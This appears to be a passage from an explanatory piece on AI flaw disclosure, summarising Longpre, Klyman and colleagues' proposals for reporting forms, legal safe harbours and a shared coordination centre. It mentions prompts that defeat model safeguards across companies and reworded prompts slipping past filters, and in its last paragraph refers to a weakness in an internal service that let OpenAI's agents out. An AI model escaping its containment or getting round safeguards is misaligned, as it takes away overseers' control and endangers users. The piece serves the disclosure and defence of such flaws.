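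Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI lacks a dependable system for reporting flaws. Someone who finds a bug in ordinary software can often report it under published rules that promise the maker will not sue and sometimes offer a reward. AI companies' reporting programmes often cover conventional security bugs but leave out other flaws, such as a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice. The companies' terms of use may also forbid the tests that would reveal such a flaw. A researcher who finds one may then keep quiet, tell only one company, or post the prompt on social media, where anyone can try it.

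Longpre and colleagues propose a standard report form, wider disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared centre to pass each report to everyone it may affect, which nobody did with reports about the propane heater controls. The centre matters because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

A safe harbour for incident reporting protects the company from regulators and courts, unlike one for flaw disclosure, which protects the researcher from the company. Incident reports should be made quickly because people may already be in danger, whereas researchers usually delay publishing a flaw to give the company time to fix it.

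Outside researchers could not have found the weakness that let OpenAI's agents out, because it was in an internal service they couldn't access. Even a flaw they can find may be hard to fix. A programmer can often add a missing check to ordinary software in an afternoon, but a model's developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and a slightly reworded prompt may still get through when the 90 days are over.
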